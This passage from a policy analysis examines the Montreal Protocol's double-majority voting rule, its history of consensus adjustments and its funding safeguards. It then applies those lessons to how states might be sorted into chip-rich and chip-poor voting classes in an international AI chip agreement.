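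A few classification mistakes would not change this result. Eighteen developing parties would have to move into the developed class before the developing majority mattered again in a full vote. Such moves are rare, though Romania did leave the developing group after joining the EU.

The history is a warning for anyone copying the rule into another treaty, including one on chips. The parties fixed the two-thirds threshold and the two majorities in the text, but the balance between the two groups depends on who joins. If two groups of similar size negotiate a rule to protect both, it may protect only the smaller group a decade later.

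### Abstentions and absences

The treaty counts only parties that are "present and voting". UNEP's *Draft rules of procedure for meetings of the parties* (1989) defines these as the parties that are at the session and vote yes or no, so abstentions don't count. An adjustment therefore needs at least twice as many votes in favour as against overall, and more votes in favour than against within each class.

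An abstention makes both the overall majority and the class majority easier to reach. Suppose that all 148 developing parties support an adjustment today, while ten developed parties vote yes, nine vote no and 30 abstain. The ten are a majority of the 19 developed parties that voted, so the adjustment passes and binds all 49. If the 30 had voted no, it would have failed among developed parties by 39 votes to ten. A developed government that dislikes a proposal but does not want to be seen opposing it therefore risks helping it pass by abstaining. Under the 1987 rule, a large consumer took less of a risk by abstaining because its consumption still counted in the total.

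The treaty does not specify what counts as a majority of the developed parties if all of them abstain or walk out. The developing parties could argue that nobody in the other class had objected. The developed parties could reply that a rule requiring their majority cannot be satisfied without any of their votes. The second reading seems better, because otherwise the developed parties would lose the rule's protection by boycotting the vote.

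Absences and abstentions can also make the requirement for a majority of developing parties matter again. This happens if all 49 developed parties vote but 50 developing parties are absent or abstain, because the remaining 98 developing voters are exactly twice the number of developed ones. Small delegations sometimes miss sessions, particularly when a meeting runs late on its last night. The 1989 draft left open whether two thirds of the parties or only a majority had to be present for a decision.

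The draft also let any party demand a secret ballot. In a secret vote on an adjustment, the secretariat would have to collect the two classes' ballots separately. If all the ballots went into one box, the secretariat could count 132 votes for a proposal but could not tell whether 25 of them came from developed parties.

### How the EU votes

The EU and all its member states are parties. Under the Vienna Convention, in matters within its powers, the EU may cast as many votes as it has member states that are parties. To prevent double voting, it may not vote if its members do, and vice versa. The 1989 draft rules repeat this. The wording does not require all those member states to be present.

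The EU now has 27 members, which make up a majority of the 49 developed parties. If every party votes, the EU alone can block any adjustment or supply the developed majority needed to pass one. An adjustment backed by the EU's 27 members and 105 developing parties would pass with 132 votes, even if the United States, Japan, Russia, Britain and all the other developed parties voted against it.

Those other developed states have 22 votes. They could stop the adjustment only if at least 44 developing parties voted with them, which would bring the votes against to 66, a little over a third. In London in 1990, the Community had 12 of the 29 developed votes, so it needed three more either to block a proposal or to form a majority of the developed parties.

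The protection therefore applies to developed countries as a class, not to each country in it. This matters most to the United States, which had a large weight in the 1987 consumption test. It now has one vote in a class where the EU can cast more than half the votes. The EU's majority depends on its members staying together. If they voted individually, three defections would leave 24 votes, one short of a majority.

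### Timber and climate finance

The International Tropical Timber Agreement of 2006 also divides its members into two classes, producers and consumers. Each class has 1,000 votes, however many countries it contains. A producer's share depends partly on its forests and timber exports, while a consumer's share depends mainly on its imports. When members cannot reach consensus, an ordinary decision needs more than half of the votes cast in each class, and some decisions need larger majorities.

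This design combines the two ideas that the ozone treaty used one after the other. Economic weight still counts, but only within a class, so a large importer can outvote small importers but not the producers. There is also no overall two-thirds count for one class to dominate. If fifty more producers joined, they would have to share the same 1,000 votes, and a decision would still need a majority of the consumers' votes. The timber rule therefore avoids the two-to-one problem, but it requires calculating and recalculating every member's votes.

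Governments came close to a double majority for climate finance too. Before the first conference of the parties to the UN climate convention, in Berlin in 1995, they had to agree on voting rules. The secretariat's draft, modelled partly on the ozone treaties, allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) describes how Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters opposed any such vote on substance because it would make it harder for them to block a strong agreement.

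Countries also disagreed about how to make financial decisions. Developing countries wanted to be able to vote on them, while donors, especially the United States and France, wanted consensus. An agreement was emerging on a double majority of donors and recipients, but the United States and some EU countries blocked it by holding out for consensus. The oil exporters then proposed a three-quarters majority for all decisions, including financial ones. Developing countries liked this proposal, but donors would have lost every vote, and Depledge notes that it had no chance.

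Donors refused for the climate the double majority they had accepted for the ozone layer five years earlier, perhaps because the sums at stake were potentially far larger and a donor majority would have protected them only as a group. The United States could still have had to pay for something most other donors supported, whereas consensus let it refuse alone. Depledge reports that nearly three decades later the voting rule, with its alternatives for financial decisions, was still in brackets and the conferences were still deciding by consensus.

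## Why adjustments passed by consensus

The parties have never used the double majority to pass an adjustment. They adopted all seven sets by consensus, meaning that no party formally objected. The voting rule may still have shaped the results, because a government bargains differently when it knows that others can outvote it. But governments also had other reasons to agree, since the treaty offered money, later deadlines and access to trade, and industry kept finding better substitutes for the banned chemicals.

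### Seven adjustments and no vote

The table lists the main change at each meeting. Dates apply to developed parties unless the entry says otherwise.

| Meeting | Main change |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Ended CFCs and halons in 2000; the 1987 treaty had only halved CFCs and frozen halons |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Moved the end of halons to 1994, and of CFCs and two solvents to 1996 |
| Vienna, 1995 | Set the first end date for methyl bromide (2010) and the first HCFC timetable for developing parties |
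| Montreal, 1997 | Moved the end of methyl bromide to 2005 and set 2015 for developing parties |
| Beijing, 1999 | Limited what developed parties could go on producing for sale to developing ones |
| Montreal, 2007 | Moved the end of HCFCs to 2020, and to 2030 for developing parties |
| Quito, 2018 | Allowed three more uses of HCFCs after 2020 |

The 1992 adjustments gave industry the least warning. According to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, they became binding on all parties on 22 September 1993. Developed parties had to stop producing halons, except for essential uses, by the end of that year.

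*Framework for the Future* (Kemp, 2014), a study of how the UN climate talks might introduce voting, names the Montreal Protocol as a treaty that allows votes but had by then made every decision by consensus. The parties also adopted the 2018 adjustment by consensus.

A November 2025 article in Grist, an American environmental magazine, appears to contradict this. It said that the Protocol "didn't vote on anything until 2016", without naming the vote. It probably meant the Kigali meeting of October 2016, but the parties did not vote there either, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016), from IISD's reporting service. Indonesia wanted a later freeze on HFCs for developing parties, but said it would not block consensus and asked the meeting to record its position. Russia, speaking also for four of its neighbours, wanted contributions to the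 treaty's fund for HFC work to be voluntary. It dropped the demand on condition that it could first explain its objections for the record. The parties then adopted the Kigali Amendment.

The date probably comes from a misread citation. *Obstructionist Tactics in Decision-Making* (2024), a briefing for the plastics treaty talks, says in an endnote that the Protocol "had passed all decisions by consensus through 2016", citing a later version of Kemp's study published in a journal in October 2016. So 2016 is probably the year Kemp's evidence ends, but a reader could easily mistake it for the year of the first vote.

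### The HCFC deal of 2007

The 2007 adjustment is the best test of the procedure, because it imposed large new costs on countries that had earlier resisted them. When governments first discussed phasing out HCFCs sooner, around 2001, developing countries strongly opposed the idea, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007). HCFC production in China and India was growing much as CFC production had earlier.

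By 2007 governments had submitted six proposals for earlier dates, a number that the Environmental Investigation Agency (2007), a campaign group, called unprecedented. Four came from developing parties: Micronesia, Mauritania, Mauritius, and Argentina and Brazil jointly. The other two came from the United States and, jointly, from Iceland, Norway and Switzerland.

HCFCs warm the climate as well as destroying ozone, and the American delegation argued that earlier dates would do more for the climate than the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States had refused to join. Some delegates told the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that the Americans had "marching orders" to bring climate into the ozone talks before two climate meetings later that month. More sceptical observers suspected the Americans of trying to draw attention away from the UN climate negotiations.

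The EU also supported earlier dates, which would require little change from it because its own law already banned the sale and use of newly made HCFCs from 2010, as the industry group EFCTC (2007) told its members. The European Commission's delegate said that alternatives existed for most uses, but thought that the climate effects should be dealt with in the climate talks. India agreed about the climate effects, and its main demand was for technology on fair and favourable terms.

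China was the largest producer of HCFCs and the main opponent of earlier dates. Its delegates said alternative technologies were lacking, that the economy would suffer, and that the treaty could not succeed without the support of the affected industries. Argentina and Brazil wanted a legal link between the new limits and the money to meet them. Japan was willing to maintain payments to the treaty's fund but not to increase them, and Kuwait called the idea unrealistic.

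After an open session, a smaller group negotiated in private from Tuesday to Friday. It spent much of the week on financing, with advice from the fund's staff and the technology panel. The other hard question was the baseline, the level of use from which later cuts would be measured. The United States suggested the average of 2008 and 2009, while many developing countries wanted 2009 and 2010 or later years.

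A year's difference mattered because HCFC use was growing quickly. Suppose a developing country used 1,000 tonnes in 2009 and its use grew by 10 per cent a year. The American baseline would be about 955 tonnes, and the later one 1,050. Each limit is a percentage of the baseline, so the later baseline would raise every limit by a tenth. On Friday evening the negotiators accepted the later baseline in exchange for larger cuts.

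The table shows consumption limits before and after the deal, as percentages of the baseline. The new figures come from the decision's text, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol with regard to Annex C, Group I*, published by the International Environmental Agreements Database Project. The small amounts still allowed from 2020 for developed parties and from 2030 for developing ones were only for servicing existing equipment.

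| From | Developed, before | Developed, after | Developing, before | Developing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 35 | 25 | no limit | no limit |
| 2013 | 35 | 25 | no limit | 100 |
| 2015 | 10 | 10 | no limit | 90 |
| 2020 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 65 |
| 2025 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 32.5 |
| 2030 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2.5 (ten-year average) |
| 2040 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The parties presented the deal as ending HCFCs ten years sooner in both developed and developing countries. For consumption in developed countries, the change was mostly in name. The old schedule already allowed them only 0.5 per cent from 2020, and the new one allows the same 0.5 per cent as an exception to a ban. Only the 2010 limit became stricter. The treaty had only frozen developed countries' production, but the deal required it to fall in the same steps as consumption, apart from an allowance for supplying developing countries.

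Developing countries took on far greater commitments. Under the old schedule, the country in the example could have increased its use to about 1,770 tonnes by 2015 and kept it there until 2040. The new schedule limited it to 341 tonnes from 2025.

In return, the decision promised that money from the treaty's Multilateral Fund would be "stable and sufficient to meet all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs of complying, such as converting a factory. The decision also required the Fund to change two rules. Until then, the Fund had not paid to convert factories built after July 1995, which excluded much of China's newer industry. It had also been unwilling to pay for a second conversion at factories that had used its money to switch from CFCs to HCFCs.

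Argentina and Brazil got only part of the legal link they wanted. Under the decision, the parties accelerate the phase-out "on the basis of" a list of points, including funding. But the annex that changes the treaty contains only the limits. If donors paid late, the limits would still apply, and a developing country would have to seek relief under Article 5.

China said the new schedule would be economically difficult but committed to meeting it. Russia also mentioned the difficulty and said it wanted compromise.

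The Fund then paid for most of the work that followed. Its chair told the Kigali meeting that by October 2016 it had approved 142 national plans for phasing out HCFCs and a separate plan for closing down production in China. Guatemala exceeded its limit in 2013 and 2014 but returned to compliance by 2015. Atmospheric measurements indicate that total chlorine from HCFCs peaked in 2021, about five years earlier than scientists had projected.

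The climate benefits are harder to measure. In 2007 delegates heard estimates of 18 to 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in avoided emissions. But the actual benefit depended on what replaced HCFCs, and many manufacturers switched to HFCs, which the parties later had to control in Kigali.

### The methyl bromide dispute

The parties found it harder to agree on the pesticide methyl bromide. American law required the United States to phase it out by 2001, so the American government pressed other countries to match that date. Countries whose growers relied on it resisted, including several developing countries that exported crops. The parties settled first on 2010 and then on 2005 for developed countries. They gave developing countries until 2015 and promised them money for alternatives. Congress then postponed the American deadline to 2005.

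The parties had agreed on a phase-out date, but in 2003 they could not agree on how much farmers could use after it under exemptions for critical uses. Their rules let them settle the question by a two-thirds vote, but they instead called the first extraordinary meeting in the treaty's history, in March 2004. There they agreed to limit new production for critical uses to 30 per cent of each party's 1991 level, with any further need met from stocks. Later that year they failed to finish the exemptions for 2006, so they held a second extraordinary meeting in July 2005.

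The parties also avoided a vote on an adjustment. In December 2005 the European Community proposed changing the methyl bromide schedule for developing countries, and the parties postponed the question.

The exemptions still shrank, from about 7,500 tonnes for 2008 to 4,400 tonnes for 2009, with the United States getting 20 per cent less than it had asked for. By 2016 alternatives had replaced 99 per cent of the controlled uses, the head of the treaty's secretariat said in UNEP's *Report of the Twenty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2016).

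### The case for the threat of a vote

Kemp argues that the possibility of a vote makes consensus easier to reach. A country can hold out until it gets what it wants if every decision requires consensus, but when the others can vote, it risks getting nothing and so has a reason to settle. Melissa Blue Sky, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, put this more strongly to Grist: "The only reason consensus works is because there is a threat of a vote."

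The climate talks are weak evidence for this view, although its supporters often cite them. The talks have no agreed voting rule, and individual countries regularly hold them up, but cutting fossil fuels costs far more than replacing refrigerants, which could also explain the delays.

The Rotterdam Convention, which covers trade in hazardous chemicals, is a better comparison. It requires exporters to respect an importing country's decision on whether to accept a listed chemical, which is a much lighter obligation than a ban. But listing a chemical requires consensus, and *Obstructionist Tactics in Decision-Making* reports that by 2023 a few countries had kept chrysotile asbestos off the list for 17 years. Cost alone does not easily explain why they blocked such a light obligation for so long.

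The Rotterdam parties also showed how hard it can be to reach a vote. In 2022 supporters of listing proposed a new annex, to which three quarters of the parties could add chemicals. At the 2023 meeting, opponents objected to the chairs of a working group, disputed that the parties had exhausted their efforts at consensus, and demanded secret ballots. The vote came late on the last night, and the proposal fell seven votes short. The Montreal Protocol also allows a vote only after efforts at consensus have failed, so a determined minority could use the same tactics there.

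In the ozone talks, Russia's behaviour in 2007 fits the theory best. Russia found the new HCFC schedule difficult and could not get money from the Fund, but it did not try to stop the deal, and it could not have won a vote on its own. However, Russia also left that meeting with permission to use 212 tonnes of CFCs for inhalers and with agreement on a further exemption for its aerospace industry. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account does not connect these exemptions with HCFCs, but they gave Russia a reason to keep the meeting friendly, apart from any possible vote on the schedule.

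China is a harder case for the theory. To defeat a proposal in a full vote today, China would need about 65 allies. In 2007 it might not have found enough, since Argentina, Brazil and several African and island states wanted earlier dates. But the other parties would have gained little by outvoting it. The treaty's limits on HCFC production came from the Beijing Amendment of 1999, which only 132 of the 191 parties had ratified by 2007. China, the world's largest producer, did not ratify it until 2010. A vote in 2007 could have lowered China's limit on consumption, but China would have had no limit on production until it chose to ratify the amendment.

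Governments also seem not to have expected to vote. At Kigali, 47 of the 142 countries attending had not submitted their delegates' credentials by the last day, although the secretariat had warned that this could cost them the right to vote. In 2007, the meeting accepted the credentials of 114 of the 160 parties attending. A government preparing for a close vote would probably have submitted proper credentials.

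Governments that meet every year also have reason not to outvote each other because the losing side can obstruct later work. At the 2012 climate conference, the president declared agreement over Russia's objection. The following year, Kemp reports, Russia held up one of the climate treaty's subsidiary bodies for two weeks. The ozone parties need each other's cooperation on budgets, exemptions and compliance, so a majority that forced through an adjustment could expect trouble on other business.

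Consensus alone does not show that the threat of a vote produced agreement. Kemp cites a survey in which 79 per cent of international institutions practised consensus, though only 47 per cent had it in their rules. Diplomats seem to prefer it for its own sake. Ministers in the Council of the EU also usually agree without voting, but they sometimes vote, which keeps the threat believable. The ozone parties have gone more than three decades without voting on an adjustment.

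### Money and the Article 5 safeguard

Donors gave the Multilateral Fund $440 million for 2000 to 2002, $474 million for 2003 to 2005 and $470 million for 2006 to 2008, or a little under $160 million a year. They agreed on $507.5 million for 2015 to 2017. The current budget, for 2024 to 2026, rose to $965 million, largely because of HFCs. These sums are modest for a programme that serves well over a hundred countries, and donors could afford to be generous in a way they could not with fossil fuels.

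Developing countries also share control of the money. The Fund's executive committee has seven members from each class. If it cannot reach consensus, it votes by the same double majority as the Meeting of the Parties. Two thirds of the committee is ten of its 14 members, but seven donors and three recipients could not pass a decision, because three is not a majority of the seven recipients. Both class majorities matter in the committee, unlike in the full Meeting of the Parties, because the classes have equal numbers of seats.

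By 2007 the Fund's recipients also had a financial reason to want stricter rules. Developing countries were due to finish phasing out CFCs in 2010, and some observers feared that donors would then let the Fund shrink or merge it into another body. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, many delegates from developing countries saw new HCFC commitments as a way to keep the funding going. This helps explain why four of the six proposals came from developing parties.

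Under Article 5, a developing country that reports a shortfall in the promised help is safe from non-compliance proceedings at least until the next meeting. The country must first have "taken all practicable steps" to comply, and its notice does not cancel the obligation. Under UNEP's text of the London Amendment, the Meeting of the Parties decides what to do by the same procedure it uses for the Fund, so a majority of developed parties can refuse a proposed solution. The developing parties do not have to accept the donors' solution either.

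The parties have also been lenient without such a notice. In 2007 they agreed to wait until 2010 to examine whether developing countries were complying with the limits on carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that some laboratories could not yet replace. In Kigali they promised very hot countries a similar delay for 2025 and 2026 over HCFCs used in certain cooling equipment. A government that expects this treatment takes less of a risk by accepting a hard target.

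This is a reason to be careful about copying the voting rule by itself for chips. In 2007 China obtained money and promises of technology, and it could rely on Article 5 if either failed to arrive. A state asked to accept stricter limits on its accelerators would have none of these unless the founding agreement provided them.

### Deadlines, trade and substitutes

Later deadlines, like money, make limits easier for developing countries to accept. By the time a distant limit applies, other countries will have developed and paid for the alternatives. In Kigali the parties went further and divided the developing countries into two groups, with later dates for India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states, so negotiators could win over reluctant countries one group at a time.

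Delay also costs donors money. Before Kigali, the technology panel estimated what each of four proposed HFC schedules would cost the Fund. It put the North American proposal at $3.4 billion to $5.3 billion and India's slower one at $9.3 billion to $14.2 billion. India's would also have prevented only about a third as much warming gas from developing countries. Donors therefore had a financial reason to press for early dates, and they could offer some of the savings to countries that agreed to them.

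The treaty's trade measures instead discourage states from staying outside by restricting trade with them. Parties have had to ban imports of the original CFCs and halons from non-parties since 1990, and exports to them since 1993. The London Amendment extended the bans to the substances it added, and it treats a state as a non-party for any substance whose controls that state has not accepted. A state can escape the bans without joining if the parties find that it fully complies with the rules.

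A party that dislikes an adjustment can leave the treaty on a year's notice, once it has been bound for four years. The treaty's trade bans would then end its legal trade in the controlled substances with nearly every country. A small importer could have no refrigerant to repair its equipment, and a large producer would lose its export markets. The bans therefore help keep parties bound by adjustments, whether those pass by vote or by consensus.

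But the trade bans can't explain why developing countries opposed earlier HCFC dates in 2001 and accepted them in 2007, because the treaty had trade bans in both years. The voting rule was also the same. By 2007, the offer of money, the American interest in the climate benefits, and the quality of the alternatives had changed. More countries were also in favour, which may have made a vote more of a threat.

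Substitutes matter to every other explanation because they determine how much a stricter limit costs. The technology panel recommended earlier HCFC dates in 2007. By contrast, methyl bromide had no single replacement that suited every crop and soil, and the parties argued longest over it. Exemptions preserved consensus even there, because a country with a difficult use could accept the general rule and ask for an exception, as the EU, Russia and the United States did for CFC inhalers. Developed countries officially ended CFCs in 1996, but according to the secretariat the last uses stopped only in 2016.

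### How to tell the explanations apart

An adjustment can pass by consensus without money from the Fund, as the 1992 adjustment did. It required developed countries to phase out CFCs and halons years sooner, at their own expense. Developing countries had little reason to object because their own deadlines did not move. The Fund matters when an adjustment applies mainly to the countries the Fund pays, as in 2007.

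If the threat of a vote speeds up agreement, adjustments should pass faster than amendments of similar difficulty, because a vote on an amendment cannot bind a state that refuses to ratify. The HCFC adjustment took about six years from the first discussions to adoption, and the Kigali Amendment took seven years from the first proposal. The two cases differ in too many ways to settle the question, but there is no sign that the binding vote saved much time.

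Better evidence would have to come from the people who took part in the closed negotiations in 2007. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes bargaining over money, baselines and cuts, and mentions no threat to vote, but a chair could still have quietly warned of one, or someone could have counted likely supporters. Kemp interviewed 13 people for his study of the climate talks, and a researcher could similarly ask the ozone negotiators whether anyone counted votes, and whether China changed its position after such a count or after it saw the funding text. If China changed its position only after seeing the funding text, the threat of a vote probably mattered little.

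An attempt to tighten the HFC limits would be another test. The Ozone Secretariat lists no adjustment after 2018, and none since 2007 that imposed large new costs. Some delegates left Kigali expecting the parties to speed up the HFC schedule later, as they had with earlier substances. The urgency may have faded since then. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) noted that the layer is healing.

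Much would depend on the United States, which proposed two of the three most recent substantive changes, in 2007 and 2018, and campaigned for the third, in Kigali. It is still a party to the Protocol and the Kigali Amendment, but under President Trump it has fought other environmental agreements. In 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization approved limits on greenhouse gases from ships, with more than 60 in favor, 16 against and 24 abstaining. The limits still needed a second vote to be formally adopted, and Grist reports that governments postponed it for a year after the Trump administration intervened.

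## Chip-rich and chip-poor: sorting states into two voting classes

The ozone treaty sorts its members by one number, their past consumption of controlled substances per person. There is no obvious equivalent for AI chips. The Netherlands has few accelerators, but the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that every leading chip factory needs. Malaysia hosts many accelerators, but most belong to foreigners. Whether either country is chip-rich depends on what the founders of a chip regime choose to count.

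### Where the compute is

Epoch AI, a research institute, uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. The method works because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most chips cross a border on the way to their buyers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

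The American share is growing. It reached 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, so its average chip is a little over half as powerful as the world average.

Ownership is just as concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or any computing power they rent abroad.

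Researchers at Oxford used the websites of nine large cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, to count the places where customers could rent accelerators at the end of 2024. They did not measure computing power. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports 132 hubs in 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suitable for training AI models, and the other nine had only chips suited to running them. Brazil was the only country with a hub in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. A New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald gives the researchers' figures by operator.

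| What the researchers counted | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute delivered since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| AI compute at the end of 2025, by owner | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | under 25%, including other American companies |
| Cloud hubs with accelerators, by location | 26 | 22 | 84 |
| Cloud hubs with accelerators, by operator | 87 | 39 | 6 |

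China has almost as many hubs on its territory as the United States but far less computing power, because a hub may hold a few hundred chips or a few hundred thousand. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains that counting hubs shows whether a type of chip is available in a place, but not how many there are. The method can therefore identify states where no large cloud provider has accelerators, but it cannot rank the others by computing power.

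Even wealthy countries have little compute compared with the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together had less computing power than one site in Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Poorer countries have less still. According to the World Bank, middle-income countries other than China and India had 48 per cent of the world's people in June 2025 but 1 per cent of the capacity of the world's top 500 supercomputers.

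### Four possible tests

Counting the accelerators on a state's territory is the closest equivalent of the ozone test. A per-head count would also put China in the same class as the ozone treaty does. China has about a sixth of the world's people and a tenth of its AI compute, so it falls below the world average per head and would be chip-poor.

A small state could easily be chip-rich on the same test. Epoch AI converts different kinds of chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a leading chip of 2023. Its estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.4 per thousand people. A country of one million people with one data centre of 20,000 H100-equivalents would have 20 per thousand.

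Counting total compute avoids this but may leave very few states in the chip-rich class. The United States and China hold all but about 18 per cent of the world's compute, so a threshold of 5 per cent might admit only those two. Each would then have a veto, because a majority of two is two.

Smuggling makes any count of installed chips unreliable. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. Some probably came through Malaysia. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A registry based on import records could therefore credit Malaysia with chips that are running in China.

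If accelerators were counted by the nationality of their owners, Malaysia would not be classed as chip-rich just for hosting foreign-owned chips. This approach has some basis in law, because a state may claim authority over its own companies abroad as well as over what happens on its territory. Both Malaysia and the United States can therefore regulate an American data centre near Kuala Lumpur. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States to see how often authority overlaps in this way. American companies ran 18 per cent of the projects but accounted for 48 per cent of the total investment, and for 56 per cent of investment in projects with reported AI uses.

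The same dataset shows how hard an ownership test would be to apply. Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operator of projects worth 36 per cent of the investment. An operator may also own neither the building nor the chips. Governments that want to look independent can buy "sovereign" AI services from American companies, but Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that these often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. A national company that owns American chips but needs American software and export licences to use them may have little control over them.

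A third possibility is to count states that can design or make chips, or the machines and parts needed to make them. These states could defeat a shared ruleset by producing accelerators without the mechanism that enforces it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a companion to the design by Petrie and colleagues, describes an international body that would oversee chip production and keep a registry of factories, relevant chips and data centres. The body could do little without the cooperation of the countries where the factories are.

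However, almost every industrial country supplies some part of the AI supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements, from helium to chip design, and records separately what a country's companies supply and what happens on its territory. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one of the nine is carried out in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while Vietnam hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips. The founders would have to list the elements that count toward a state's class, and every government would know which class each draft would put it in.

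They could avoid this measurement by letting states choose their own class. Members of the World Trade Organization already declare whether they are developing countries, and other members can challenge their use of the special treatment this brings. Self-declaration works badly if one class is clearly better. A state in a small chip-rich class has far more influence on the result than one of sixty chip-poor states, so governments would have a reason to call themselves rich. If only chip-poor states received money or free compute, governments would also have a reason to call themselves poor. Requiring each state to accept the duties of its class along with the vote would limit false claims in both directions.

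### The hard cases

The table gives the likely result for each case. "Borderline" means that a plausible threshold could put the state in either class.

| State | Accelerators installed | Owned by national firms | Designs or makes chips | Likely self-declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rich | Rich | Rich | Rich |
| China | Rich in total, poor per head | Rich in total, poor per head | Rich | Unclear |
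| Taiwan | Borderline | Poor | Rich | Rich, if admitted |
| Netherlands | Borderline | Poor | Rich | Unclear |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Rich per head | Borderline | Poor | Rich |
| India | Borderline in total, poor per head | Poor | Borderline | Poor |
| Malaysia | Rich per head | Poor | Poor or borderline | Poor |

Only the United States is in the same class under every test. China's class depends mainly on whether the test is per capita, although its capacity to make chips is also smaller than its reputation suggests. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. China would still belong with the chip-rich on a manufacturing test, because even a modest supply of accelerators outside the rules could undermine them.

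Taiwan is the hardest case. TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so inspectors would need access to its factories before anyone else's. But Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations, it is not a party to the Montreal Protocol, and China treats it as a province. A chip regime open only to UN members would let China, but not Taiwan, vote on rules for factories in Taiwan.

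The World Trade Organization got around this by admitting "separate customs territories" as well as states. Taiwan joined under that label in January 2002, weeks after China. A chip agreement could use similar wording, but China would have to tolerate Taiwan as a full voting member of a body that deals with security, which is much more sensitive than tariffs. If China refused, TSMC could accept inspections by contract, but Taiwan would then be following rules it had no part in making.

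The Netherlands is a clearer case of a state with power over the chip supply but little compute of its own. Nobody can currently make the most advanced chips in quantity without ASML's machines, yet Dutch companies own hardly any of the world's accelerators. A test based on chip ownership would put the Netherlands in the same voting class as Kenya.

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have money and energy, and both are buying chips on a large scale. Liu and Turobov find that Gulf companies operate in few parts of the supply chain. The chips come from American designers under American licences. The NZ Herald describes a deal under which an Emirati company kept out Chinese technology in exchange for access to Nvidia and Microsoft products. A test based on installed chips would classify both states as chip-rich, although the US government could stop their next delivery.

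India is large enough to matter on any measure of total compute, but it has too many people to rank highly on compute per head. Its government subsidises computing power and models in Indian languages, and many engineers in India design chips, mostly for foreign companies. India would be easy to classify as chip-poor today, but it is the state most likely to need reclassification within a decade.

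Chips in Malaysia can have owners and users in other countries. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described Malaysia as on course to become the world's third-largest data centre country by 2026. If new rules switched off some of those chips, the foreign owner would lose the use of the hardware, a customer in China might lose computing power, and Malaysia would lose tax revenue and jobs. These different losses are a reason to decide what a vote should protect before choosing how to sort states. Ownership is the better test if the vote is meant to protect investment, and the location of the chips is better if it is meant to protect territorial control.

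The strongest case is for sorting states by their capacity to make chips. This puts the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands in the chip-rich class, which matches their practical power, and factories are harder to move secretly than accelerators. But it also puts the Gulf states in the same class as countries with no data centres, and it gives no special protection to the owners of most of the hardware outside the United States.

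### Who decides when a state changes class

A fixed threshold would soon become obsolete. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* calculates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the computing power sold each quarter would be nearly a hundred times as large after five years. If a state's stock of computing power started at an eighth of the threshold and grew at the same pace, it would cross the threshold in 27 months without gaining on other states.

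A threshold set as a share of world compute would keep up with growth, but a state could fall back into the chip-poor class because others had bought more chips. The ozone treaty keeps its classes stable with a cut-off date. A chip regime could do the same, but some states would soon be in the wrong class. The founders might prefer a review every few years, based on the registry's figures, with changes taking effect only after the next round of votes.

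The members could instead vote on each state's class, but this would let a majority decide who votes in each class on later changes. Suppose the chip-rich class has six members, including the United States and China. Those two need one ally to prevent a majority in their class. If the meeting moved two more states into the class, bringing it to eight, the United States and China would need two allies. But if the new members were Saudi Arabia and the UAE, the United States might gain both as allies, because they depend on American licences.

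A technical body would have less reason to manipulate the classes, but it would still make political choices. Aarne and Petrie do not propose voting classes, but they would have their international body decide which chips are relevant to AI, and they expect its thresholds to need renegotiation. If a regime used the same registry to sort its members, a decision to count an older generation of chips could also move a state into the chip-rich class. That state should at least be able to appeal the figures to a different body.

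### A vote among 66 states

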